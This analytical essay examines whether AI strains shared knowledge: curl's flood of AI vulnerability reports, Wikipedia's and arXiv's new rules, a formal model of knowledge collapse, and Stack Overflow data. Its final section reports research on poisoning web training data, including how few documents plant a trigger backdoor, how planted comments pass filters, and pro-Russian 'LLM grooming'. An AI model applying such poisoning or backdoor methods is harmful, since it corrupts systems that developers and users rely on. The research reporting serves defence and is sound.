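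The curl team has had to keep finding new ways to cope with security reports, and it took July 2026 off from them in what Stenberg called the *curl summer of bliss* (2026). He cleared the queue in September, but his newsletter *Daniel's week* for 13 September 2026 records that the next wave arrived within days. In late October there were about ten new reports a day, according to the 24 October issue. A full week at that pace would bring 70 reports, about twenty times as many as a year earlier.

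From 26 October the curl project required people to file all but the most serious vulnerability reports in public, so that outsiders could help assess them, but this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit minor flaws before a fix is out. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) explained that the key maintainers were at the limit of what they could manage. The project could not dismiss minor vulnerabilities, because if it refused to register a flaw in the international catalogue, someone else could.

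Ten days later, a free scanning service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email, about three months' worth at the 2025 rate. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, counts five that the team accepted as vulnerabilities, all minor, and 36 that were ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one was wrong and proposed a fix that would have created the flaw it warned about. The team had asked for the scan, and the 41 real problems were worth knowing about, but no user had ever run into most of them, and eleven remained unfixed nearly two weeks later. The project has also begun to raise its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, which reduces the paperwork for each report.

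Reports have at times arrived faster than the project could handle them, but the backlog has not grown without limit. There is also no good evidence that the load is driving people out. One member of the security team stepped down in October, and Stenberg's *Daniel's week* for 16 October gives no reason. Many people have joined. By 21 November the project had merged code from more than 200 people in 2026, a record, and five newcomers had each contributed at least ten changes, according to Stenberg's newsletter for that week. Many of these contributors use AI, so it has added to the project's capacity as well as its workload.

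But someone has to review the newcomers' code, and curl now limits each contributor to two open proposed changes at a time. A famous project can also attract volunteers more easily than an obscure one. In April, maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend in reports. Their experience would better show whether small teams survive it.

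Some of the reports curl receives may stem from earlier ones, because whenever the project announces a set of fixes, researchers run AI tools on them to look for similar mistakes and omissions. Nobody has estimated the reproduction number, the average number of further reports each report leads to. It should fall as the supply of old flaws runs out, unless new code adds flaws just as fast. Reports from fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program random input until it fails, levelled off in a similar way, and some people expect AI reports to do the same within a few years. They had not done so by 5 December 2026, when Stenberg's latest newsletter described the number of reports as still quite large. The team had 19 vulnerabilities waiting for publication and had postponed another 25 findings from Anthropic until after its next release.

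### New rules at Wikipedia and arXiv

Wikipedia's volunteers have concentrated on making bad text quicker to remove. The encyclopaedia's own article *Artificial intelligence in Wikimedia projects* quotes a reviewer of new articles who complained in 2025 of being "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts". Deleting an article normally requires a seven-day discussion. Since August 2025, administrators have been able to skip the discussion for unreviewed AI articles that meet certain criteria, such as containing a chatbot's remarks to its user, according to Heise's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*. An editor quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* explained that deleting bogus content has to be as quick as generating it.

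In March 2026, Wikipedia editors tightened the rules by barring text generated by language models from both new and existing articles. People may still use AI to suggest improvements to their own writing (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content*, a further Wikipedia guideline, allows editors to undo a series of contributions without reviewing each one if the contributor has a history of AI use.

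Under this last rule, anyone who wants a removed passage back must first check its sources and rewrite it where necessary, according to Wikipedia's page on presumptive removal. Previously, a volunteer had to show that the passage was bad before removing it. In the example of the ten volunteers, the change would be like letting each of them close 20 reports a week instead of five. Editors can also easily reverse mistakes by restoring removed text and deleted articles. However, the rules work only against text that someone recognises as AI-written, and it is unclear how much they have reduced reviewers' workload.

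The scientific archive arXiv faces a harder problem, because it allows researchers to use AI. Authors post papers there before formal peer review, and volunteer moderators decide whether each one belongs. Monthly submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and only two more years to reach 40,363. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, adds that the latest month produced almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators. Gault (2026) reported for 404 Media that the moderators are struggling to keep up.

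The archive first tried to punish carelessness. It can now suspend authors for a year if a paper contains unmistakable signs of unchecked AI output, such as invented references or stray instructions from the model (CERN Courier, 2026). Research-integrity experts welcomed the rule but doubted that anyone could enforce it on such a scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Enforcing it requires someone to spot the invented references, which takes time that is already scarce.

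On 1 October 2026, arXiv therefore limited everyone to two submissions a month, with no more than three under consideration at once. Boboris calls this a stopgap while the archive improves its tools and procedures. The cap restrains the most prolific authors but does not limit total submissions, so about 20,200 people submitting two papers each would match September's record. It is not yet clear whether submissions have fallen, and the cap has intensified a wider debate about protecting the scientific record (Jones, 2026, *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?*).

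Academic conferences can require everyone who submits a paper to review other people's, which is less practical for an open archive. Reviewing capacity then grows with the number of authors, but this works less well if AI lets each author write more papers. If every paper needs three reviews, someone who submits five papers instead of one owes fifteen reviews instead of three, but AI has not given that person more time to read carefully.

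### Which losses could become permanent

The variety of sources in search results is a shared stock, which researchers could track by counting how many top results rest on independent evidence. Both the wider web samples and the search experiment suggest some loss of variety. Neither shows a threshold, and nobody has yet measured whether AI pages written from other AI pages make the loss self-reinforcing. The loss is reversible while the original pages stay online, since a search company could change its ranking to favour them if it could reliably tell originals from rewrites. A ranking change would not bring back originals that their owners had already taken down for lack of visitors, unless an archive had kept copies.

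Checking capacity has a clearer threshold, because a backlog grows whenever reports arrive faster than people can handle them. Overload could plausibly drive out reviewers, which would worsen the overload, but this is unproven, and at curl the number of contributors has risen. A project can clear a backlog, even overnight if it closes old reports unread, but an experienced team is much harder to replace. If curl's maintainers all left, new ones might need years to learn the code well enough to judge a subtle flaw, so the loss would be irreversible in practice for people who rely on the program in the meantime.

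The remedies can also make a commons less open. Avasthi (2026) objects that, under arXiv's cap, moderators' time now limits how much science enters the record each month. A rejected paper counts towards the cap, so a researcher with three sound results and one rejection has to wait. Such rules protect reviewers by turning away some work worth reading, and it is hard to tell how much because nobody has read the work turned away.

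## Whether people will stop adding to shared knowledge

When a programmer asks about a bug on a public forum, the answer stays there for the next person who has the same bug. If the programmer asks an AI model instead, the answer may be just as good, but nobody else sees it. If enough people switch, shared knowledge may go out of date faster than people replace it.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) makes the fullest formal case that such a decline could have a point of no return. It uses "knowledge collapse" to mean that people no longer contribute enough to shared general knowledge to maintain it. An earlier paper, *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, used the term for a different danger, in which reliance on AI narrows what people know towards the most common ideas.

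### Two kinds of knowledge

General knowledge, such as how a disease progresses or how bonds differ from shares, is useful to a whole community. Context-specific knowledge, such as a patient's symptoms or an investor's tolerance for risk, concerns one case. People need both to make good decisions, and they often learn both at once. A doctor who puzzles over a difficult case learns about the patient and a little about the disease, which could help other doctors.

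The doctor's reward comes almost entirely from treating the patient. The doctor's effort also adds to general knowledge, but that mostly benefits others, so it gives the doctor no reason to work harder. If an AI system supplies good advice about the patient, the doctor loses much of the reason to make the effort, and the addition to general knowledge is lost as well.

The model tracks the stock of general knowledge, X. This is a precision, meaning 1 divided by the variance of the errors in what the community knows, so a higher X means more accurate knowledge. From one period to the next,

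1/X(t+1) = 1/(X(t) + λG·I·e) + Σ²

Here e is the effort each person puts into learning, λG is the general knowledge that a unit of effort yields, and I is the number of people who pool what they learn. Their product is the community's contribution in one period. The world also changes, as new diseases appear and software moves to new versions. Σ² is the error these changes add each period, however well people understood the world before. If everyone stopped learning, 1/X would grow by Σ² every period and X would shrink towards zero.

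People choose their effort by weighing its cost against its benefit to themselves. In the simplest version, a decision is worth 1 if the person judges both the general situation and the particular context closely enough, and nothing otherwise. The best choice then satisfies

e^(α−1) = λI·G(X)·g(Y)

The left side is the added burden of a little more effort, and α sets how steeply that burden rises. On the right, λI is how much people learn about their own context from a unit of effort, and G(X) is the probability that general knowledge is accurate enough. Y is the precision of a person's context-specific knowledge, which is the sum of what they knew at the start, what they learned through effort and the accuracy of the AI's advice, τA. The benefit of slightly more precision is g(Y), which falls as Y rises because someone who is probably right already gains little from more information.

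Effort therefore rises with X, since understanding a patient's symptoms is worth more when medicine knows how to treat them. It falls as τA rises, because the AI has already supplied much of what the effort would have taught. The loop is self-reinforcing because when people make less effort, the next period starts with less general knowledge, which makes effort even less worthwhile.

### When the loop becomes a trap

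Whether the loop creates a threshold depends on how sharply people cut their effort as the stock of shared knowledge, X, shrinks. When X is small, the effort they choose is proportional to X raised to the power 1/(2(α−1)), while the effort needed to keep X steady is roughly proportional to X². If α − 1 is less than 1/4, the first exponent is greater than 2, so the effort people choose falls faster than the effort needed as X shrinks. The collapsed state is then locally stable, meaning that a community with close to zero knowledge will lose what remains.

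With α = 1.2, for example, the power is 2.5. Halving a small stock cuts effort to 18 per cent of its earlier level, but maintaining the smaller stock takes 25 per cent, so the stock keeps shrinking. With α = 1.5, halving the stock only halves effort, which leaves more than enough for the stock to recover. For a trap to exist, a 10 per cent fall in the reward for effort must cut effort by more than a third.

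If people respond less sharply than that, better AI still reduces general knowledge, but there is no threshold. *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from the authors' research centre, the Stone Center, gives the example of professions with mandatory training, whose members have to keep learning regardless of what AI can do.

If people respond more sharply, the stock can have two stable levels under the same conditions, as phosphorus does in the lake with b = 0.6. An illustrative case has α = 1.2, Σ² = 1, λI = 5 and λG·I = 50, with people starting at a precision of 1 about their own context. Nobody has estimated these quantities.

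| AI accuracy (τA) | Stock below which knowledge collapses | Stock at which it otherwise settles | Decisions that succeed at that stock |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.0006 | 0.79 | 47% |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.43 | 38% |
| above 0.56 | any level | none | falls towards 0 |

As AI improves, the healthy level falls and the threshold rises, so a wider range of starting points leads to collapse. The two levels meet when τA reaches about 0.56. The stock of knowledge is then still a little above 0.2, but the healthy state no longer exists, so knowledge declines towards zero even if AI improves no further. People's judgements about their own context improve throughout the first three rows, but their decisions get worse because they understand the general situation less well.

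Pooling knowledge more widely has the opposite effect, because each person's effort then adds more to the shared stock. But Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the AI accuracy a very large community can tolerate rises only with the logarithm of its size. Making the community ten times larger adds the same amount of tolerance whether it starts with a million people or a hundred million.

How the pooling is done also matters. A companion paper, *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), studies AI systems that learn from people's beliefs and feed a summary back to them. It finds that replacing specialised systems with a single global one makes people worse informed about at least one subject.

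### What cannot be undone in the model

Suppose AI accuracy in the example rises above 0.56 and stays there for some time. If regulators then withdraw AI advice completely, people start learning again, and shared knowledge returns to 0.79 as long as its stock is still above 0.0006. Below that level the loss is strictly irreversible, because even without AI, people would gain too little from learning for the stock to recover. Reducing AI accuracy without withdrawing the advice requires a larger remaining stock. Cutting accuracy to 0.3 works only while the stock is above 0.01, and cutting it to 0.5 works only while it is above 0.07. The temporary ban that Acemoglu and colleagues derive as a first remedy also works only if the stock is still above the threshold that applies without AI.

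The law of motion also limits how fast the stock can fall, because 1/X never grows by more than Σ² in a period. If everyone in the example stopped learning at once, the stock would take about 14 periods to fall from 0.79 to 0.07, about 100 to reach 0.01 and more than 1,700 to reach 0.0006. The model doesn't specify how long a period is. If it is a year, it could be too late for a modest restriction within two decades, but strict irreversibility is so remote that it hardly matters for policy.

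The result changes much more if AI can add general knowledge of its own. Acemoglu and colleagues consider this in an extension about synthetic data, which here means new information that AI produces without human effort. It adds a constant, τsyn, to the community's contribution:

1/X(t+1) = 1/(X(t) + λG·I·e + τsyn) + Σ²

Knowledge can no longer vanish, because even a community that makes no effort receives τsyn each period. The economists conclude that their main insights hold, since more accurate advice still lowers the stock. It does, but there may no longer be a threshold. In the example, people contributed about 3.0 units of precision per period before AI. If AI adds 0.03, a hundredth of that, there is only one steady level for each value of τA. The stock declines smoothly as AI improves and never falls below about 0.16. That would be a severe loss, but people could reverse it by restricting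 AI, however long they had waited.

### The assumptions behind the collapse

The trap at zero depends on the assumption that context-specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge. The paper's example is a doctor who observes the symptoms but doesn't understand the disease. If context-specific knowledge had even a little value alone, people would keep acquiring it when X was zero, and the general knowledge they produced as a by-product would keep X above zero. There could still be a trap at a low level, but general knowledge would not disappear.

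AI advice can also help people who understand very little. A patient who knows no medicine can take the right pill if an AI system gives accurate advice. This weakens the claim that individuals need general knowledge, but the advice still depends on a source of medical knowledge. If doctors were the only source, and they stopped publishing what they learned, the advice would go out of date.

For that reason, the assumption that AI adds no general knowledge matters most. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, call it the model's most vulnerable assumption and give AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures as a counterexample. They add that AI may help people share what they learn, for instance by turning a quick software fix into documentation. Such help would raise λG in the equation, so less effort could produce as much general knowledge.

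Mathematical discoveries in 2026 contradict the assumption in at least one field. In November the start-up Physical Superintelligence used AI to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computers, so no human mathematician had to find the proof. Scott Aaronson's *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) reports that the proof checker Lean has certified the proof and that human experts have worked through it and understood it, which makes it part of general knowledge.

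Mathematics is a favourable case, however. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that AI can create real novelty where a machine can check the result, as in games and formal proofs. A theorem also stays true, so mathematics has almost none of the depreciation that Σ² represents. In medicine, reasoning from old records cannot reveal that a new drug has a rare side effect, so someone has to observe patients. Software lies between mathematics and medicine. An AI agent, a model that takes a series of actions with tools, can run a program and detect that a new version has broken something, but this adds to the commons only if someone publishes the discovery.

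Another objection is that the people in the model all behave alike and live for a single period. Robbins argues in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that this leaves out older experts whose main concern is to preserve knowledge and pass it on. They don't work for the private reward that AI takes away, so they would contribute even when novices learned nothing. Robbins notes that their contributions have the same mathematical effect as synthetic data. In the example, they would need to supply only a hundredth of the earlier contribution to remove the threshold.

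But if today's novices learn little because AI does their work, there will be fewer experts in thirty years, and Robbins's constant contribution will shrink. Neither version of the model tracks people through their careers, so neither can show how long older experts would delay a decline.

The collapse requires people's effort to respond very strongly to its reward. Kallel and El Louadi stress that no one has measured this response, and they expect it to vary widely. Doctors and lawyers face licensing rules, lawsuits and damage to their reputations if they stop learning, while someone fixing a personal website does not. They suggest measuring how public contributions change as teams and firms get AI tools at different times. That would measure only the short-term response, though, and a collapse depends on the long-term one. They also recall that Socrates, in Plato's *Phaedrus*, feared that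 writing would make people forgetful. They don't think such false alarms settle the question, because earlier technologies mostly stored and transmitted reasoning, whereas AI can do the reasoning itself.

The economist Thiemo Fetzer thinks the model understates the danger. In *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, he argues that markets already pay well for predicting what individuals will do and poorly for checking and replicating public claims. This is a reason to expect people to under-supply general knowledge even where they still work hard, but it does not strengthen the effort response, on which the threshold depends.

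### Models in which AI also writes the archive

In *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web*, Nettasinghe and Zhao (2026) simulate an archive that people and language models both add to and learn from. Five quantities change together: the archive's size, its quality, people's skill, the models' skill and the number of questions people ask the models. A gate representing editors and moderators admits a larger share of AI text when that text is more accurate.

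With modest AI contributions, both the archive and human skill grow more than they would without AI. In the worst of nine scenarios, AI contributes at ten times the human rate, and people learn more from AI answers than from the archive. Quality, human skill and model skill decline together. Less skilled people ask more questions, which brings in more poor AI text.

The paper reports that a stricter gate prevents this collapse. But the scenario with the stricter gate also raises the human contribution rate fivefold and cuts the AI rate from 0.5 to 0.3, so the gate may not be the only cause. The paper also describes tipping points, but all nine scenarios start from the same values and differ only in their settings. To show two stable states, runs with the same settings would have to start from different values and reach different outcomes.

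A similar caution applies to *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which links human thinking, data quality and model capability in three equations. It places the critical level of AI dependence where the simulated decline is steepest, but a steep decline can be fully reversible, so that level need not be a point of no return. The paper describes its model as conceptual and unvalidated. People can also end up worse off without crossing a critical level. In a model by Baumann and colleagues, described in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026), AI helps less as more people use it, and welfare can fall below its pre-AI level.

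### What happened to public questions

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, is the best-studied case. The first version of *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2023) estimated that ChatGPT had reduced weekly posts there by 16 per cent. It compared the change on Stack Overflow with the change on similar platforms over the same months, which removes the effect of anything that influenced all of them equally. The published version put the fall at 25 per cent within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. According to *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026), posts about the most widely used programming languages fell the most. These languages appear most often in AI models' training data.

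In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined which questions people stopped asking, using over two million questions from 2020 to 2025. They had an AI model rate the difficulty of a random sample of 54,600 questions about the programming language Python. Basic questions fell from 33.5 per cent of the total before ChatGPT to 6.7 per cent three years later, while advanced questions rose from 15 to 53.8 per cent. The fall in easy questions was concentrated in common topics, on which AI models had plenty of training data.

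If most of the missing questions had already been answered elsewhere, the commons may have lost little. But these figures are shares, so if the total number of questions fell by more than 72 per cent, people also asked fewer advanced questions than before, even though advanced questions made up more than half of those that remained. The loss of basic questions could also matter if answering them is how newcomers become regular contributors.

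A fall of that size has happened on at least one related site, a forum for developers who use the Ethereum blockchain. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) counts 8,316 questions in 2022 and 873 in 2025, a drop of 90 per cent. The median wait for a first answer rose from 3.4 to 12.8 hours. This could be a loop in which people who answer questions leave, waits get longer and fewer people ask. But the forum began losing experts before ChatGPT was released. Its highest-rated users wrote 53.5 per cent of accepted answers in 2020 and 10.9 per cent in 2022. The paper concludes that AI may explain the fall in questions and the longer waits, but not the loss of experts. Interest in Ethereum may also have changed.

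A study of Reddit, a site that hosts thousands of discussion communities, found a different result. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 practical-advice communities, on subjects such as law and personal finance, with 90 hobby communities. It used the same six calendar months before and after ChatGPT's release. Posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1 per cent relative to the hobby ones, and the 95 per cent confidence interval excludes a fall of more than 3.4 per cent. AI-written posts could have hidden a decline in human ones, but by 2024–25 their share had risen only two or three percentage points more in the advice communities than in the hobby ones.

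Ibrahim and Zaki also applied their method to 66 dates before ChatGPT existed. Communities devoted to casual curiosity appeared to lose 18 per cent of their posts after ChatGPT's release, but they had been shrinking at about the same rate for years. Such trends could account for some published estimates of ChatGPT's effect, though finding them on Reddit does not prove that Stack Overflow had them too. The first six months also came early in the adoption of AI. In a later comparison covering 2024 and 2025, posts to the advice communities were 24 per cent higher relative to the hobby ones, but by then Google had changed how it presented Reddit's pages. People may also go to Reddit for other people's experience and judgement, which AI replaces less easily than code.

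### Wikipedia's readers and editors

The evidence for Wikipedia points the same way as for Stack Overflow, but less strongly. According to a summary by Acemoglu and colleagues, *Wikipedia contributions in the wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu, Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2025) found that people read and wrote less on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute for the encyclopaedia. Ibrahim and Zaki describe the effects on contributions as bounded. A fall in reading could eventually reduce editing, since some readers become editors, but ordinary substitution would also make both fall at once.

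Nettasinghe and Zhao fitted part of their simulation to monthly counts of new pages, active editors and page views from Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, for the 33 months before and after ChatGPT's release. The coefficient for human contributions fell from 0.70 to 0.22, and the one for AI contributions rose from almost zero to 0.96. The fit uses page views to represent the number of questions people ask AI models, so the AI coefficient measures how closely new pages tracked readership. Anything besides AI that changed that relationship after 2022 would also have changed the coefficient. The coefficients are not a direct measurement of AI replacing editors, because nobody checked which pages AI had written.

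### Threshold or ordinary substitution?

A large fall in questions can occur without a threshold and do serious damage without a feedback loop. Suppose programming answers lose half their value every two and a half years, the rate that Nettasinghe and Zhao assume for open-source software, and the flow of new answers drops permanently by 90 per cent. The stock of useful answers would fall by about half in three years and eventually settle at a tenth of its old level. If people then went back to the forum at their old rate, the stock would recover at the same pace.

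Most of the evidence fits the simpler substitution account. The number of questions fell most where AI had the most training data, as it would if people used AI wherever it worked. The collapse model predicts the same pattern at first, so this evidence doesn't distinguish the two accounts. Their predictions would differ only once AI stopped improving. Contributions would then level off under the substitution account, but would keep falling under the collapse model if they had passed its threshold. AI improved throughout the period these studies cover, so their data can't be used to test this difference.

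If a community's members resumed contributing after losing access to AI, that would be evidence against a trap. AI is a much closer substitute for Stack Overflow than for Reddit, so the contrast between the two sites is not evidence of a trap.

Kallel and El Louadi propose watching the quality of AI advice. They expect it to decline in fields where people have stopped contributing. If it did not decline over a long enough period, they say, that would count against the theory. This tests their own simplified version, in which AI depends on the shared stock of knowledge. In the baseline model of Acemoglu and colleagues, the accuracy of AI advice is set outside the model, and people's ability to use the advice declines.

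### How well the pattern fits

Shared knowledge is a stock in the required sense if it means up-to-date answers that anyone can find. The number of new questions measures only the inflow, which can fall while the stock remains useful. Kallel and El Louadi also suggest that knowledge may be moving into private chats and company wikis rather than disappearing. AI companies may then hold more information about common software faults than any forum ever did, but the shared stock would still have shrunk because that information wouldn't be public.

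The loop has a clear mechanism, but nobody has measured its central link, in which a smaller stock of shared knowledge leads people to do less to renew it. There is good evidence from Stack Overflow that better AI leads to fewer public questions, but that pressure comes from outside the loop.

The formal case for a threshold is stronger here than for training on AI-written text, because the model has two stable states under the same conditions. But the case is fragile. It requires effort to respond more than fourfold to its reward, and in the worked example a tiny contribution from AI or dedicated experts removes the threshold. Given what AI has already discovered, a complete collapse of general knowledge across all fields looks very unlikely. A trap is more plausible in a narrow field where facts change quickly, machines cannot check the answers and few people have a professional duty to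 keep learning.

In such a field, the damage could be irreversible in practice long before it became strictly impossible to reverse. Old answers would survive in archives, but restoring the supply of new ones would require training new experts and persuading them to share what they find, which could take many years even if people wanted to do it.

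## Whether poisoned data can permanently spoil the web as a training source

People also damage training data on purpose. Data poisoning means placing material where developers will use it for training, to change how a model behaves. The commons is again the public web, and the stock is the text on it that developers can safely use without checking who wrote it and why. Poisoning is deliberate, but it could do lasting harm to the web by accident. For example, a site owner who wants to frustrate one company's crawler (the program that collects pages) may leave text that every other developer collects too.

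### From a public page to a model

Crawlers copy web pages, other software extracts the text, and filters discard duplicates, spam and anything that looks badly written. The rest becomes training data. A model learns to predict the next word in this data, so if the same response always follows a certain phrase, the model may learn to respond that way. The effect can be a general leaning, such as favouring one company's products, or a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present.

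In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues estimated that about $60 would have been enough to poison 0.01 per cent of either of two large image training sets, according to *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The training sets listed web addresses instead of storing the pictures. Some of the addresses had expired, so anyone could buy them and change what they showed.

Web text passes through filters before it reaches a training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues estimated how much planted text would get through in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026). They inserted their own text into stored copies of pages that already had reader comments, without posting anything on live sites. About 3.4 per cent of the pages they sampled had comments. Extraction kept 72 per cent of the planted text, and 5.5 per cent of the pages that still contained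 it passed the filters.

Multiplying these figures gives a 0.13 per cent chance that an attempt on a random page would reach the training set. That is small, but it is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in the collection that supplied the filters, which is 0.067 per cent. Pages with genuine comments passed only slightly more often, at 7.2 per cent, so the filters did little to detect the planted text. The estimate may be too high, because some sites block automated posting, and it covers only one set of filters.

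### A fixed number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They chose a simple backdoor, which was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size.

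Earlier research had usually measured poison as a share of the training data. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for a standard 600-million-parameter model and only 0.00016 per cent for the largest one. If the larger share had been necessary at every size, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 poisoned documents, and poisoning would get harder as training sets grew. If a fixed number is enough, the poisoner needs no more documents as training sets grow, while the web has more and more places to put them.

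Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean text. Another likely reason is that ordinary text rarely contains the trigger, so it does not train the model to respond to it differently. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found that adding similar clean examples without the trigger can strengthen a backdoor in small models, probably because the model learns from the contrast to associate the behaviour with the trigger.

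Graf and colleagues' figures suggest that the amount of poison also matters more than its share of the training data when the poison gives a model a general leaning. They trained models on text that praised one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. A 65-million-parameter model trained on about 260,000 tokens of this text favoured the chosen company 9.5 percentage points more often than a clean model did. A 1.3-billion-parameter model shifted by 11.2 points after training on about 520,000 tokens, although they made up a tenth as large a share of its training data.

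The 250-document result has several limits. Leading models are far larger than 13 billion parameters, and gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor survives realistic safety training, a later stage that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. They did use a backdoor to make a model comply with such requests, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. But they put those examples into the data for fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts an existing model. Developers usually choose that data themselves, so outsiders have less access to it.

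Later studies differ on how much of the poison's effect clean training removes. In Graf and colleagues' experiments, teaching the models to follow instructions cut the largest shift in the 65-million-parameter model from 18.6 points to 7.4. At the same share of poison, it cut the shift in the 1.3-billion-parameter model from 19 points to 2.6. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that a more harmful backdoor could survive clean later training in models with up to 4 billion parameters and was stronger in the larger ones. That backdoor hardly ever worked with only 2,500 poisoned documents, so 250 are not enough for every behaviour. The type of poison may explain why the two studies' results differ, since later training is more likely to change a general leaning than a response to a rare trigger.

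### Poison already on the web

Some people who object to AI companies collecting their work have started feeding crawlers bad data. One kind of tool traps a crawler in an endless maze of computer-generated pages to waste its time. A service called Poison Fountain supplies plausible text and code with deliberate errors.

Zhang and colleagues looked for this material in Common Crawl's records for January to June 2026. They checked eight web addresses that Reddit users had identified as sources and found 564 distinct documents from three of them, all run by the tools' own developers. Crawler traps had produced 550 of the documents, mostly incoherent text, and Poison Fountain had produced only 14. The researchers also searched part of FineWeb, a public training collection built from Common Crawl, and found one page from a trap among more than 443 million documents.

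These counts are not comparable with the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments, because those documents all taught the same response to the same trigger. Poison Fountain's errors are mostly unrelated to one another, so they may act more like noise. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on these errors, and the errors' effect is unknown.

The filters let most of the faulty code through. Three people checked a sample of Poison Fountain's code and found defects, such as references to nonexistent functions or broken logic, in 66.5 per cent of the documents. A public pipeline for selecting training code accepted 93.6 per cent of the service's code, compared with 95.0 per cent of real code. That pipeline takes code from public repositories, so someone would first have to upload the faulty code to one.

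The results for text varied much more. Three pipelines accepted 0.1, 13 and 51 per cent of the service's text, but they filtered for format and style, not accuracy. Having a language model check the content may not be enough either. Six models given the same instructions as human checkers agreed with the checkers much less than the checkers agreed with one another.

### Propaganda written for chatbots

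The best-known attempt to influence chatbots through the web is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that a French government agency exposed in February 2024. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual language model, reports that the network has over 190 websites and published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024 alone. The sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers instead of writing their own, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned in February 2025 that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at human readers, a tactic now called "LLM grooming".

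A month later NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found little evidence that grooming works. They asked four chatbots 13 questions about pro-Kremlin narratives. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) reports that only 5 per cent of the answers repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to Kremlin-linked sites. Alyukov and colleagues attribute such references to "data voids", subjects on which little credible information is available.

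The choice of questions may explain much of the gap between 5 and 33 per cent. According to Lawfare, NewsGuard asked about false claims that the network was known to have spread, which made the chatbots more likely to repeat them. The chatbots may also have improved. UTS describes a later, informal test in which ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of NewsGuard's false claims and linked to fact-checkers.

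Deliberate grooming can also exploit data voids, which are subjects on which searches find few legitimate sources. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, refers to earlier research suggesting that hostile states may target these subjects. A network that publishes thousands of articles about an obscure claim can easily become the main source on it. If people contribute less to public knowledge because they ask AI instead, there could be more data voids. Reliable reporting on these subjects would help even if nobody could shut the network down.

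Neither percentage separates claims the chatbots learned in training from claims they found in a live search. The difference matters for repair because a search company can remove a site from its results within a day, while removing a learned claim may require more training or a new model.

### A threshold for one model

The gibberish backdoor began to work somewhere between 100 and 250 poisoned documents. This threshold is for one behaviour in one model, and crossing it doesn't change the web. If the web contains 250 of these documents and a developer removes 200 before training the next model from scratch, 50 remain, half the number that failed in the experiments. The new model doesn't inherit the old one's backdoor, so there is no hysteresis, unlike in the lake with b = 0.6.

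Poison can still accumulate, because pages may stay online for years. If a fixed number of documents is enough to poison a model, accumulation also makes filtering harder. To leave only 100 poisoned documents, a filter must remove 60 per cent of them if there are 250, but 99 per cent if there are 10,000. That is a serious practical problem, but the web would have a tipping point only if poison kept spreading after people stopped adding it.

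### Whether poison reproduces

Poison could spread by itself if text generated by poisoned models ended up on the web and poisoned later models. Backdoors are poorly suited to this because users rarely type the trigger, so most of the text they publish from the model will not contain the hidden behaviour.

A false claim could spread more easily. A chatbot repeats it, someone publishes the answer, and a later model trains on that page. Each page that repeats the claim would count as one case in calculating the reproduction number. Tests of chatbots measure only how often they repeat false claims, and nobody has measured how often people publish those answers or how much the published answers influence later models. The Pravda network also publishes so many pages itself that it is hard to tell from the spread of its claims whether they reproduce.

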